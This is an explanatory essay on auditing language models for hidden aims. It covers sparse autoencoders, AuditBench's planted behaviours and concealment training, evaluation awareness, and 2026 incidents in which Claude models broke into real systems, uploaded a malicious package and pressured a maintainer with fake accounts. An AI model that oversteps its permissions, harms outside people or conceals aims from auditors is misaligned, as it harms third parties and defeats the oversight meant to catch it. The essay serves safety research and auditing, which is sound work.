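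The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data all found its hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Because that team lacked both the parameters and the training data, the result does not show which mattered more, though it is often taken as a success for interpretability.

One way to find the answer was to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features people can try to name. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why splitting is necessary. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, rather than the one neuron per concept that researchers had hoped to find. Neurons 1 and 2 together might represent "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread".

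In that example, the activations (3, 2, 1) could come from a sentence about a cat on a chair:

(3, 2, 1) = 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1) + 0 × (0, 1, 1)

The cat feature has strength 2, the chair feature has strength 1, and the bread feature is inactive. A real autoencoder has to learn the features as well as their strengths. It approximates each activation h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which cannot be negative. Training minimises

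|h − approximation|² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Features usually far outnumber neurons, so many different combinations of features could reproduce the same activation. The second term favours combinations in which most strengths are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Researchers name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common.

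When the model gave an odd answer, auditors could look up which features were active. Some of these features responded to text about reward models and their errors. The passages that activated them most strongly included the planted documents, so auditors could use the features to find relevant training data.

Besides examining the model's internals, the successful teams looked for the aim by searching the training data directly and using behavioural attacks, which are prompts designed to make a model reveal what it conceals. When Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques, already knowing the aim, one effective attack asked the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This worked because the model had learned to conceal the aim only when writing as the assistant. Someone with no access to the model's internals could therefore have found the aim, although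 the fourth team did not.

The planted documents also made the aim easier to find than an accidental one would be, because auditors could look for text describing the supposed errors. An unintended aim might come from thousands of slightly flawed scores, with no text describing it.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

A contest between four teams is too small to rank methods, and the teams cannot repeat it once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran more than 11,000 audits.

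Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. These included always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, some copies learned from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using either a milder method, which taught them to imitate evasive answers, or a stronger one, which also penalised revealing answers. Combining the two ways of teaching a behaviour with the two ways of training concealment produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

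The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many chats in which the audited model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
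| A helper supplies many different opening words for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the audited model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, because the auditor seldom used them or used them badly.

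Five tools read or changed activations, including the honesty direction and a sparse autoencoder. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
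| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

An extra tool can harm an audit by wasting the auditor's time. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

The sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where the model criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever someone brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, the auditor found features about AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two input-output tools.

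A useful clue did not always lead to the right conclusion, because someone still had to interpret it, as with the spike at age 38 in the income model. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the specific situation in which the model cheated.

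These results are good evidence that access to a model's internals does not automatically help an auditor, but weaker evidence about what human experts could do with that access. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of tool may matter less as auditors improve. As with backdoors, behaviours that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

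Other experiments favour internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 contest in which auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. In another study, a language model compared activations from before and after training and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than it could by prompting. This method suits developers, who have both versions of the model, but an outside auditor may have only the finished one.

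### Internal evidence before a release

During alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was probably being tested. For the model's 2025 system card, a published report on its abilities and safety test results, Anthropic used interpretability to check whether this recognition affected its behaviour. Researchers found directions in the model's activations associated with recognising tests, suppressed them, and ran tests again. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, which suggests that recognising the tests had accounted for some of the earlier good behaviour.

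In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, singled out this work as an influence. It is probably the best example of researchers using internal access to answer a question about norms that an ordinary test could not. OpenAI and Apollo could delete remarks about tests from the written reasoning, but only when the model wrote them down. The suppression method can also act on recognition that the model doesn't write down. However, changing activations can disturb other parts of the model, which might cause some of the extra misbehaviour.

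By the time Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it had a tool that turns activations into sentences, called a natural language autoencoder. One part of the tool describes an activation in words, and another part tries to rebuild the activation from the description:

activation → description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the two parts for making the rebuilt activation match the original. This favors descriptions that contain useful information, but it doesn't reward them for being true. A description could contain a false detail and still help the second part rebuild the activation. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

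In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder, the tool detected test recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it in its written reasoning.

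The result is a reason to distrust the evaluations, but not proof that Opus 4.6 would have used blackmail in a real case. A person can notice that a dilemma is artificial and still refuse for the right reasons. To find out whether recognizing that the scenario was artificial changed the model's decision, researchers would have to suppress that recognition and repeat the scenario, as they did for Sonnet 4.5.

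Reports from late 2026 suggest that models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, people who read only the text will miss more of it. That strengthens the case for developing methods that examine a model's internals, whether or not the present ones are good enough.

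Pre-release audits can catch crude problems. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its methods could identify models it had trained to openly sabotage the company. Those methods gave no warning of what happened later that year.

### What internal evidence added to the 2026 investigations

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network and were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

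Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Most of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments on Mythos 5:

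| What the investigators did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | The copies attributed 79% of it to real systems; in the incident, the model clearly did so in 1% of its actions |
| Added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, then reran it | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the harmful step about 45% of the time |
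| Added a line stating outright that a host was on the live internet | The model stopped pursuing the upload by that route |

The model could recognise real systems, but strong hints did not stop it. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

The investigators also looked inside the model for signs of doubt it had not written down. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, activations associated with words like "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. The investigators applied the natural language autoencoder to 234 actions in which the model had explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

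Anthropic says these results are inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggest that the model's statements differed from its internal state. That seems right, because the first difference is small, and interpreting the second would require knowing how often the tool produces the same signal when the environment really is a simulation.

Investigators also interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm. In 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that denied it, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text. A similar analysis of an internal research model had a better comparison. Descriptions of rationalising appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model carried on with its task, but did not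 appear reliably in answers in which it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped.

Behavioural experiments were enough, without evidence from activations, to show that Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had been told it lacked permission. The model had written that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators reran the model from a point in the attack, it acted against the target 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was then 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. A firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero.

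Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its internal tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting such text. This is a little surprising after the July mistake. Both kinds of text depend on the model describing itself honestly and accurately. The argument relies mostly on the rerun experiments, which do not depend on this.

The audits before release had not included a security exercise with conflicting signs of realism and no permitted solution. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's problem of incompleteness, since nobody had thought to specify that situation. Inspection did not make up for this omission in advance either. After learning of the incidents, the investigators built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. They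 did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave in a real system.

A separate incident occurred in July during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team put significant work into investigating this incident and the earlier ones.

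AISI's own investigation relied on simulated replications, the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies.

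They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. On that view, a developer can decide that a model is unsafe to leave unsupervised without first discovering what it believed. The model's beliefs matter more when the developer tries to fix it, because a model that misreads evidence may need different training from one that recognises the danger and continues. Better evidence from the model's internals would be most useful for telling these cases apart.

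### Could interpretability rule out deception?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot rule out deception in systems they do not understand. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He presented this as a race, because very powerful models might arrive before the means to inspect them.

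Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so failing to find a deceptive aim does not prove that there isn't one. A sparse autoencoder, for example, always reproduces a model's activity with some error, and the aim might lie in the part it misses or in a mislabelled feature. Nanda was no more confident in behavioural tests and recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

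Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei wanted a method that would detect *most* problems, while Nanda denied that any method would soon provide high confidence that a model had none. They disagree more about how much a large investment could advance the field. The evidence so far supports Nanda on reliability. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals sometimes made audits worse, and in the 2026 investigations Anthropic did not treat the hints from such tools as decisive. The evidence also supports continued work, since the Sonnet 4.5 study found something that auditors could not have found by reading the model's answers.

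Interpretability teams have changed their plans accordingly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reconstruct how whole networks work towards solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of neural networks' mechanisms, but now gives more attention to work that could help within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

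Sparse autoencoders had contributed to the disappointment. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams split the same model into different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

Some researchers are more hopeful again. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are much tidier than the field had believed. A preliminary study of one open model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that roughly 90% of what its neurons respond to can be described as one main concept with a few related ones. In *I Can See Everything*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the work important but the excitement overdone, and noted that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Even if the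 figure is right, an auditor who knew what each neuron responds to would still not know which combination of them amounts to an aim. The AuditBench auditor correctly named features about programming problems but missed the cheating.

Companies already have to decide how much confidence their audits justify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It bases this on the training process, an alignment assessment, deliberately flawed training runs and experience with earlier models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

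The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because they found the safeguards or alignment training convincing. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

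Their review was brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access for the four cybersecurity incidents, including to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.
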